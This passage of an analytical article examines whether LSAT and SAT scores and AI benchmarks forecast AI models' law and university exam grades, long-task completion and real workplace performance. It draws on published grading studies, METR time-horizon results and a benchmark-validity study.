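| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 55.8 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 53.2 | 63.2 |

The last two are small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The six larger models did about as well on the new test as on the old ones, so memorization probably doesn't explain their scores.

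On the April 2025 test, someone with one wrong answer still gets the maximum score of 180. Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 therefore all get a 180, six points above the median for people admitted to Harvard Law School. Because of this ceiling effect, any forecast based on these scores predicts the same grade for all four, even if one would do much better than the others in law school.

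The percentages of correct answers differ slightly, but the differences could easily be luck. If each of the top five models had the same 98.4 percent chance of answering any question correctly, the standard deviation of their scores would be about √(0.984 × 0.016 / 77), or 1.4 percentage points. The actual standard deviation is also 1.4 points, so this test gives no reason to think any of the five is better than the others. Their order also changes on the older tests, where Kimi K2 Thinking falls from first to fifth and Gemini 2.5 Pro rises from fifth to second.

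The models are a little easier to tell apart over a thousand questions. On the older tests, the standard deviation among the top five is about 0.66 points, while chance alone would produce about 0.43. That implies a reliability of nearly 0.6, so some of the differences are probably real. But the best and worst of the five differ by only 1.6 points, which is little more than one question on an ordinary LSAT.

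Changing a model's settings can affect its score more than switching to a different model. When Ku turned off the reasoning that models do before answering, GPT-5's score on the April 2025 test fell from 98.7 to 93.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4's fell from 98.7 to 90.9. Both drops are larger than the gap between any two of the top five models. Ku also gave the models one question at a time, while students must complete a whole section in 35 minutes.

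### Law exams graded on the student curve

The first results from law school exams were much weaker. In *ChatGPT Goes to Law School*, Choi, Hickman and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT take four exams at the University of Minnesota and graded its answers blind along with their students'. It averaged a C+. GPT-4 did better on standardized legal tests, but its stronger performance didn't always carry over to courses. Barros, in the *Stetson Business Law Review*, reported that GPT-4 did relatively well on many bar exam questions and very poorly on some types of law school exam. Barros suggests that the bar exam result had more to do with the structure of the questions than with GPT-4's abilities.

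Professors at the University of Maryland's law school have since had three OpenAI models take their final exams. They graded o3 and GPT-5.5 on the same curve as their students. The table combines results from two TaxProf Blog posts, *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* and *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*.

| Model | Exams from | Grades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-turbo | three semesters before o3 | between B+ and D |
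| o3 | spring 2025 | A+, A+, A+, A, A−, B+, B+, B |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | A+, A+, A, A, A, probably A− twice, B+ |

The two A− grades in the last row are uncertain because TaxProf Blog lists "three As, two As". The second "As" is probably a misprint for A-minuses.

The professors concluded that GPT-5.5 did not noticeably outperform o3 and arguably did worse. If an A+ counts as 4.33 and an A as 4.0, o3 averaged 3.79 and GPT-5.5 averaged 3.92, or 4.0 if the uncertain grades were As. GPT-5.5 looks worse only if one excludes two of o3's lower grades, which raises o3's average to 4.0. The professors attributed one of those grades to their leaving out part of the instructions for the Secured Transactions exam, and the other to o3's outdated knowledge of administrative law.

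Eight grades per model are too few to settle this, because grades varied so much from exam to exam that the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.22, larger than the difference itself. The professors say the apparent plateau may be noise, though they also see a similar plateau on other legal benchmarks. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, the top three models were within 0.3 points of each other at about 88 percent in October 2026, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*. Course grades also have a ceiling, since a model that already gets an A+ in torts can't get a higher grade.

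The grading may also have favored or penalized o3, because it was apparently not fully blind. For the next round, the professors planned to have the registrar paste the AI's answers into the normal exam software so that they could grade "truly blindly".

### A forecast from the student line

To see what the LSAT would forecast for a student with a 180, take an invented law school class with an average LSAT score of 170 and a standard deviation of 4. For the correlation with first-year grades, use 0.42, LSAC's average for enrolled students. The forecast, in standard deviations above the class's average grade, is:

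0.42 × (180 − 170) / 4 = 1.05

The typical error is √(1 − 0.42²), or about 0.91 standard deviations. If grades follow a bell curve, the forecast for a student with a 180 is about the 85th percentile of the class, and about two thirds of such students would finish between the 56th and 97th percentiles.

The corrected correlation of 0.60 describes applicants, so it would be wrong to use it here. The forecast also varies by school, from 0.4 standard deviations above average with the lowest raw correlation in LSAC's study (0.15) to 1.5 with the highest (0.61).

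Turning this into a letter grade requires two more assumptions, that grades in the invented class average a B+ (3.33) and that their standard deviation is 0.5. The forecast for a 180 is then 3.86, between o3's average and GPT-5.5's. The same line can also forecast grades from the LSAT scores that OpenAI reported for its older models.

| Model with an LSAT score | LSAT | Forecast grade in the invented class | Actual law school grades of the same or a similar model |
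| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 149 | 2.23, about a C+ | C+ average (ChatGPT) |
| GPT-4 | 163 | 2.96, about a B | B+ to D (GPT-4-turbo) |
| GPT-5 | 180 | 3.86, between A− and A | 3.79 average (o3), 3.92 average (GPT-5.5) |

The line that predicts students' law school grades from their LSAT scores works surprisingly well for AI models. Models with higher LSAT scores have had successors or closely related models with higher law school grades, about as high as the line predicts for students.

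### Why the good fit is weak evidence

How well the forecasts fit depends partly on the numbers assumed for the class. If the standard deviation of grades were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the forecast for a score of 149 would rise from a C+ to a B−, and the forecast for a 180 would fall from 3.86 to 3.65. The forecasts also use the same hypothetical class for Minnesota and Maryland, although each school has its own students and grading curve.

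Only the first row of the table comes close to comparing a test score and course grades from the same model. Ku did not test o3 or GPT-5.5, so their LSAT scores are guesses based on similar models. GPT-4-turbo is a later version of GPT-4, and nobody in these studies gave it the LSAT. Even the same model could score differently if the researchers used different settings for the two tests, as Ku's results for models with reasoning turned off suggest.

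The models' scores are also far outside the range where the student line has much data. In the invented class, only about one student in 160 would have a 180, and a 149 is more than five standard deviations below average. A real school's line is fitted almost entirely to students between those two scores, so the relationship between scores and grades may not be linear at the extremes, even for people.

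The leading models' LSAT scores are also too close together to test whether grades rise with scores at the rate the student line predicts. A rule that every leading model earns grades one standard deviation above the class average, whatever its LSAT score, would fit o3 and GPT-5.5 as well as the student line does. The older models had lower scores and lower grades, but a forecast based on release date alone would also have risen from a C+ in early 2023 to near an A in 2025. Three generations of models are too few to show whether LSAT scores would improve that forecast.

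A much better test would have law professors blind-grade the eight models in Ku's study on the same exams. These models answered between about half and all of the LSAT questions correctly, and several were released within a year or so of each other. The weaker models' grades would help show whether the line has the right slope, though the top four would still be indistinguishable by LSAT score.

### An engineering course

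Law exams are a favorable case for the LSAT because they resemble it. Other courses include work that looks less like a test. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024) covered 50 science and engineering courses at EPFL, a Swiss university. GPT-4 answered 65.8 percent of the assessment questions correctly on average. At least one of eight prompting methods produced a correct answer for 85.1 percent of the questions, but earning that score as a grade would require knowing which of the eight answers to submit.

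In *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik had the free version of ChatGPT, which they identify as GPT-4, do all of the roughly 115 pieces of work for a fall 2024 aerospace control course at the University of Illinois. ChatGPT earned 82.24 percent overall and the class averaged 84.99 percent, both a B. The paper's figures imply that homework counted for 20 percent of the grade, exams for 50 percent and projects for 30 percent, since only those weights reproduce both totals.

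| Part of the course | Implied weight | ChatGPT | Class average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homework | 20% | 90.38 | 91.44 |
| Exams | 50% | 89.72 | 84.81 |
| Projects | 30% | 64.34 | 80.99 |
| Whole course | 100% | 82.24 | 84.99 |

ChatGPT scored five points above the class on exams and nearly 17 points below it on projects. For the projects, students wrote control programs and explained their designs in a report. ChatGPT's code usually had the basic functions but often failed when the parts had to work together or handle errors. Its reports described methods well but were weaker at justifying design choices.

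The close overall result therefore depends on how much exams and projects count. If exams had counted for 30 percent and projects for 50, ChatGPT would have earned about 77 percent. The class average would still have been about 84 because students did about equally well on exams and projects.

This is also the closest we have to a comparison with the SAT. OpenAI reported an SAT total of 1410 for GPT-4, though the version of ChatGPT used in the course may have been quite different from the model OpenAI tested. If the engineering students also averaged around 1410, a line fitted to their SAT scores and grades would predict an average grade for ChatGPT. Its actual grade was only slightly below average, but that prediction would have been too low for its exams and far too high for its projects.

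For the scores above, Puthumanaillam and colleagues gave ChatGPT the relevant lecture notes for each task and prompted it again to check its mathematics, which is help that students don't usually get in an exam. This help doesn't explain its strong exam results, because on its first attempt, without notes, it still got 86.7 percent on the midterms and 83.8 percent on the written part of the final.

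### A year of mathematics exams

Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, covering all eight first-year mathematics exams at University College London. They had a March 2025 version of ChatGPT answer each of the 33 questions five times and copied the answers out by hand. The markers graded these copies alongside the students' work without knowing that any came from AI. The table gives average marks out of 100.

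| Module | ChatGPT | Students | Standard deviation of students' marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applied Mathematics | 74.2 | 69.4 | 16.8 |
| Calculus and Probability | 76.8 | 75.4 | 14.2 |
| Groups and Matrices | 63.6 | 70.6 | 15.4 |
| Integration | 53.8 | 66.8 | 24.8 |
| Logic and Linear Algebra | 61.4 | 74.0 | 15.0 |
| Mechanics and Dynamics | 71.6 | 65.5 | 16.4 |
| Multivariable Calculus | 86.2 | 63.7 | 15.5 |
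| Real Analysis | 81.4 | 67.2 | 19.0 |
| Average | 71.1 | 69.1 | 15.1 |

ChatGPT's average was equivalent to a low first-class degree, the top category in Britain, and did not differ significantly from the students' average. The standard deviations in the table imply that students' marks in different modules had an average correlation of about 0.74, so a student's mark in one module predicts their other marks well. If the marks had been unrelated, the standard deviation of the students' averages would have been about 6 instead of 15.

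ChatGPT's profile was more uneven than most students'. Relative to the students, its best module was Multivariable Calculus, at 1.5 standard deviations above their average, and its worst was Logic and Linear Algebra, at 0.8 below. By a rough calculation that treats all the modules as equally correlated, only about one student in thirty would have a gap this wide between their best and worst modules. The modules that were hardest for students weren't the hardest for ChatGPT. The correlation between ChatGPT's average marks and the students' across the eight modules was −0.27, though with so few modules the true relationship could easily be positive.

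Walker and colleagues also found that ChatGPT was far more consistent than the students. If it took all eight exams again, its average would typically change by only about 1.5 marks. The students' standard deviation of 15.1 measures differences between people, so the two figures aren't comparable. Walker and colleagues attribute much of the contrast to ChatGPT answering every question independently, so that its lucky and unlucky answers canceled out. A fairer comparison would need many different models or the same students taking the exams twice.

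ChatGPT lost some marks because it failed to connect one part of a question with the next. In the first part of a number theory question, it correctly solved an equation whose solution students were supposed to use in the second part. It identified the theorem the second part needed, but often tried to repeat the first step instead of using its earlier answer, and made a mistake.

### Written coursework today

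The Illinois and London results are for models from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap on projects may well be smaller now. A committee report from MIT (2026), published in August, concludes that AI can produce credible solutions to almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate curriculum, including essays, math and science problems, proofs and coding assignments.

This is a committee's judgment after five months of meetings and research, not the result of a graded trial, and a credible solution could earn an A or a B−. The committee also judged only single assignments, so its conclusion doesn't show whether a model could complete a laboratory course or a seminar in which students have to respond to each other.

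The committee says that AI has made it hard to assess students' progress from work they do outside class. Many instructors at MIT already give exams more weight or have students write and code during class. The committee recommends oral exams, semester-long portfolios, and in-class conversations about work done at home. If colleges make these changes, grades will no longer measure what they did in existing SAT studies, and researchers will have to re-estimate the student line. Comparisons with AI would also change. In the Illinois course, giving exams more weight would have put ChatGPT ahead of the class, while an oral exam would have required a kind of performance that nobody tested.

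### Exams taken without the course

A forecast of a student's grades assumes that the student will take the course. The AI models in these studies mostly took only the exams and relied on what they had learned in training.

o3's lowest grade at Maryland, the B in Administrative Law, shows what can go wrong. For forty years, under a case called *Chevron*, American courts had generally deferred to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, in the *Loper Bright* case, after o3's training data ended. Students taking the exam in spring 2025 could learn about the change in class, but o3 didn't know about it. An LSAT score could not have warned anyone about this, because the test doesn't require any legal knowledge. A model could get a perfect 180 and have completely outdated knowledge of the law.

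The professors hadn't given o3 the case, so its grade isn't evidence that it couldn't learn the new rule. They planned to supply any relevant new cases the next time. A good grade under those conditions would reflect both the model and its materials, so a forecast would have to specify both.

A few experiments have directly tested whether course materials help. For one Maryland exam, the professors gave o3 all 70,000 words of the class notes, and it did slightly worse than without them. TaxProf Blog quotes their explanation that models can perform worse when given more text. In the Illinois course, short extracts from the relevant lectures raised ChatGPT's scores by one or two points on every kind of work. But when Puthumanaillam and colleagues gave it the same midterm solutions that students had received, before a final with very similar questions, its score hardly changed.

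These tests don't establish how well models learn from a course. The Maryland result is for a single exam, and ChatGPT's exam scores in Illinois were already high without the extra materials. In London, Walker and colleagues gave ChatGPT no course materials, so it lost marks in Integration. Its solutions relied on results that students normally learn in the third year, and so assumed things that the first-year exam expected students to prove. Lecture notes might have fixed this without making the model any better at mathematics.

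The models also differed from students in when they learned the material. A new student with a 180 on the LSAT would probably fail a Secured Transactions final on the first day of law school, whereas o3 already had most of its legal knowledge from training. Its grades could therefore match those predicted for a student in subjects its training covered well, but fall short in a course on recent law or a professor's own unpublished material.

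## Forecasting completion and longer work for AI

AI models have no exact equivalent of finishing a degree. The closest outcomes researchers can measure are whether a model finishes long tasks, whether it succeeds again when it repeats them, and whether it can get through a whole course without help. The best models now finish some tasks that take a skilled person a week, but they do much worse on companies' own work than benchmarks suggest. Admissions test scores are little help in forecasting these outcomes, and trying a model on the work itself is often easier.

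### What would count as completion

Students often leave college because of money, family or a job. A model doesn't have these reasons to stop, so whether it finishes might depend more closely on its ability, though its work can also stop for reasons unrelated to ability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, mentions test software that breaks during a run. METR's staff also have to check that each model had a large enough budget of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. Whoever runs the model sets that budget and decides whether to restart after a crash, so that person partly determines how long the model keeps working.

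To complete a course unaided, an agent would have to read the syllabus, keep track of deadlines, hand in the work and use the feedback. In the Illinois control course, the researchers gave ChatGPT each assignment, so its B reflected only its answers, while a student's B also depends on organizing a semester's work.

A course is also different from one long task. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. By that rule, a semester of weekly problem sets is a series of short tasks, while a thesis is a long one. A mistake also does less damage in a course. A student who gets 19 of 20 separate problems right earns 95 percent. If a single task has 20 steps, each with a 95 percent chance of success and no way to recover from an error, the chance of finishing it is 36 percent.

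### How long a task models can finish

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and usually takes the average time of those who succeed as each task's length. It then has models attempt the same tasks six times each and fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls h the model's 50 percent time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can handle, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

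GPT-5, which METR tested in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, down from the 14.5 hours METR reported before correcting a mistake in its analysis. The old tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so METR added much longer ones for its latest results, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

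The LSAT is limited as a forecast of how long a task an AI can complete, because its scores stop at 180. In Ku's study, GPT-5 answered enough questions correctly for a 180 when its time horizon on METR's tasks, which are unrelated to admissions tests, was about two hours. A model that can finish a week's work can't score any higher.

METR's trend is better established than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But if all the human times are too long or too short by about as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon shifts by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

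The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated how difficulty for AI rises with human time, using results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

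METR acknowledges that most of the tasks it has used are "cleaner" than real jobs because they come with full instructions and a computer can score them. Models do substantially worse when they are scored on the overall quality of their work. The November update included some tasks that require more judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A philosophy seminar or a thesis is probably more like these tasks than like writing a program that only has to pass its tests.

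### Whether a success repeats

A 50 percent success rate could mean that a model always succeeds on half the tasks or that it has an even chance on each one. METR's results for GPT-5 are in between. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If each attempt at a mixed task has an independent 50 percent chance of success, GPT-5 succeeds half the time overall. After one success on a task, its chance of succeeding again on that task is 83 percent, because the success rules out the tasks it always fails. A single trial can therefore be very informative about that task.

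Reliability matters more for a model's work than for a degree, since a student has to pass each course only once. METR also publishes horizons for 80 percent success, but it doesn't attempt 99 percent. Measuring that would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

### Work inside companies

OpenAI's estimates for its own research imply much shorter horizons. They put its agents' October 2026 success rates without human help at 46 percent on tasks that take humans two to four hours and 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight. If we treat these tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long and fit METR's curve to the two rates, the 50 percent horizon is about 2.2 hours. The curve is shallow (β is only 0.66), so the horizon for 80 percent success is about 16 minutes.

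Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar result. His figures imply an 80 percent horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons inferred from benchmark scores for comparable models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

The gap is probably real, but those ratios likely overstate it. METR's two-hour tasks are what a new hire or contractor could do in two hours, while an OpenAI researcher who already knows the project may get much more done in that time. Some of the tasks researchers assign may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of them were, an agent would have to finish all the others to reach 80 percent. Naam's benchmark horizons are also converted from an index of other scores, not measured directly.

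The criterion also changes if people can help. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention. Researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report still criticized the agents' research judgment, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organization, and compared them with a standard for employees. None met the standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Even the highest score on the index was therefore not enough to expect an employee's standard of work. The result doesn't show that the index is useless for ranking models, because a pass mark that every model misses can't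 separate better ones from worse ones.

### A validity study with models as the test-takers

None of these results estimates how well a test score predicts a later outcome across models. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) did this in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, but for common-sense benchmarks instead of admissions tests. In these benchmarks, a model must work out, for example, what an ambiguous pronoun refers to or how an everyday scene would continue. They tested 23 models from six families, released between 2022 and 2024, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The outcomes they predicted were scores on eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge about people and events.

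Larger models tend to be better at everything, so Gevers and Daelemans tested how much the commonsense scores added to a forecast that already included each model's size and its scores on three control benchmarks, which covered grammar, mathematics and logic, and graduate-level science. This is a test of incremental validity, like measuring how much the SAT adds to a prediction based on high school grades.

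They fitted the forecast to five model families and used it to predict results for every model in the sixth, leaving out each family in turn. Models in a family usually share much of their training data and methods. If one Llama 3 model helped to fit the line, a good prediction for another might only reflect the similarity between them. Leaving out the whole family is closer to the problem a buyer faces when a different developer releases a model.

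The table gives the variance explained (R²) by the best forecast that included commonsense scores. R² compares the forecast's squared errors with those from guessing the average score for every model, so it is negative if the forecast does worse than that guess. The last column uses a score that weights each answer category equally, so a model cannot do well by favoring the most common answer.

| Task | What the model has to work out | R², accuracy | R², balanced score |
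| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False Beliefs | What someone believes, even if it is wrong | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TRIP | The physical consequences of actions | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Implicature | What a speaker implies | not positive | positive |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | not positive | positive |
| TimeDial | The timing of events in a dialogue | positive | not used |
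| CEI | A speaker's emotion | negative | negative |
| SARC7 | The type of sarcasm | negative | negative |

An R² of 0.48 means the typical error is 28 percent smaller than from guessing the average. Some of the apparent gain for False Beliefs comes from a very poor starting point, since the forecast from size and control scores alone had an R² of −0.28, compared with 0.04 for TRIP. CEI had only 31 questions, which makes models' scores on it noisy and hard for any test to predict.

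A benchmark's subject was a poor guide to which tasks it would predict. Social benchmarks, for example, did not reliably predict social tasks better than other benchmarks did. Rewording a benchmark could also change how well it predicted a task. Scores on the pronoun benchmark WinoGrande had a rank correlation of 0.88 with scores on False Beliefs, but the correlation was only 0.35 for a paraphrased version of WinoGrande.

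Rankings also changed a lot between benchmarks and tasks. On average, a model moved about six places in a ranking of 23, compared with nearly eight if the models were shuffled at random. Typically, at most about one of the top three models on a benchmark was also in the top three on a given task.

Gevers and Daelemans call their cross-family results descriptive because there are only six families. The models are also old and mostly small. The criteria were short multiple-choice tests, so we can't tell from the study whether benchmark scores predict a week's work. The study is still a useful warning about AI scores in general, because scores failed to predict performance on some tasks that seem to need the same skill. It isn't direct evidence about the SAT, GRE or LSAT, which might predict performance on these tasks better or worse.

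### Building a forecast for models

A similar study could estimate how well LSAT scores predict, say, the quality of models' legal memos. The researchers would first have to define the criterion, because criteria that sound similar can give very different figures. OpenAI's 46 percent is the share of delegated tasks of a certain length that agents finished without help. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, with tasks weighted by working time. "Led" meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Because the two figures measure different things, they don't show which company has the better agents.

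The sample of models should include many families and a wide range of scores. Another model from the same family adds less information than an unrelated one. If forecast errors within a family correlate at 0.5, 23 models in six families carry about as much information as 10 unrelated models. Including weaker models reduces range restriction and the effect of the LSAT's ceiling, but a line fitted to them may not hold for the best models.

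Every model also needs the same rules about tools, prompts, spending and human help. Giving every model identical software may still be unfair, because a set of tools may suit one model better than another. METR chooses and adjusts each model's tools on a small group of tasks, then tests the model on a separate, larger group so that the adjustments don't inflate the final score. A forecast based on those scores would apply to a model with tools chosen in that way.

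The researchers could then fit an equation such as this one:

memo grade = b₀ + b₁ × LSAT score + b₂ × release date + b₃ × log of size + error

If b₁ is close to zero, the LSAT score adds little to the forecast for someone who already knows how new and how large the model is. Developers often keep the size of their best models secret, and size must then be left out of the equation. A combination of several benchmarks could also replace the LSAT score. Kearns describes a method by Ruan and colleagues (2024) that condenses many benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses them to forecast performance on new tasks.

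Testing the equation on unseen families, as Gevers and Daelemans did, shows whether it works for other developers' models, but not whether it will work next year. To test that, the researchers would fit it to models released before a certain date and predict the later ones. Forecasts about AI can go out of date quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member wrote in 2026 that, after February's results, it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and guessed instead that the horizon would be more than 100 hours.

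The published result should give the typical error, in grade points, for models not used to fit the equation, alongside the error of a forecast based only on release date. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as finishing a task, the researchers could average the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A forecast of 80 percent then scores 0.04 if the model succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Fithian used scoring rules with a similar purpose to compare ways of estimating time horizons on data held out from the fitting.

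### Trying the work itself

Colleges use admissions tests because they can't observe four years of study before deciding whom to admit. They also can't enroll the same applicant repeatedly to see how often she graduates. People choosing an AI model can often test it on a sample of the actual work and repeat each task to see how often the model completes it. For example, a law firm can give several models last year's assignments and have its lawyers grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

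A small number of trials can estimate a model's success rate as accurately as a good forecast. Suppose that models' success rates on some kind of work have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A forecast with an R² of 0.48, the highest in Gevers and Daelemans' study, would have a typical error of about 11 points. The standard error of a success rate measured on n separate tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. If p is near 50 percent, 21 tasks bring the standard error down to about 11 points. However, the tasks must be a fair sample of the work, and the result may not hold after the developer updates the model.

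Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue for measuring performance on a broad range of tasks instead of looking for an underlying intelligence. They point out that models with high scores on abstract puzzles aren't always better at answering questions, extracting information or coding. Such tests still predict something, since Haznitrama and colleagues found a strong correlation between psychological tests and standard benchmarks, but the proposal doesn't depend on the tests being useless. Dhar and colleagues also note that two models can have the same average when one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails only trivial ones, so a trial should report success at each level of difficulty. Somebody still has to choose the tasks, and a broad average may be a poor predictor of performance in a particular job.

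Trials on long tasks are expensive. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, even on tasks it has already prepared. If three professionals each attempt one 40-hour task to establish how long it takes, METR pays for three weeks of skilled labor before it tests any model. Running the agents also costs money. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, and Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 for the heaviest users. A cheap test with a known error could narrow twenty models to three before anyone pays for a full trial.

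Some outcomes are too rare or too slow to observe. A company can't wait years to find out whether a model chose a good research direction, and an emergency that happens once a decade provides almost no trials. Anyone planning for next year's models also needs a forecast, because nobody can test those models yet.

Trials can also be dangerous. Nobody should measure how often a model prescribes the wrong drug by letting it treat patients unsupervised. A hospital could test the model on past cases or simulated patients instead, but it would then have to predict the model's performance with real patients from those results. It would need evidence that earlier models' results on such tests had matched their performance under supervision in real clinics.
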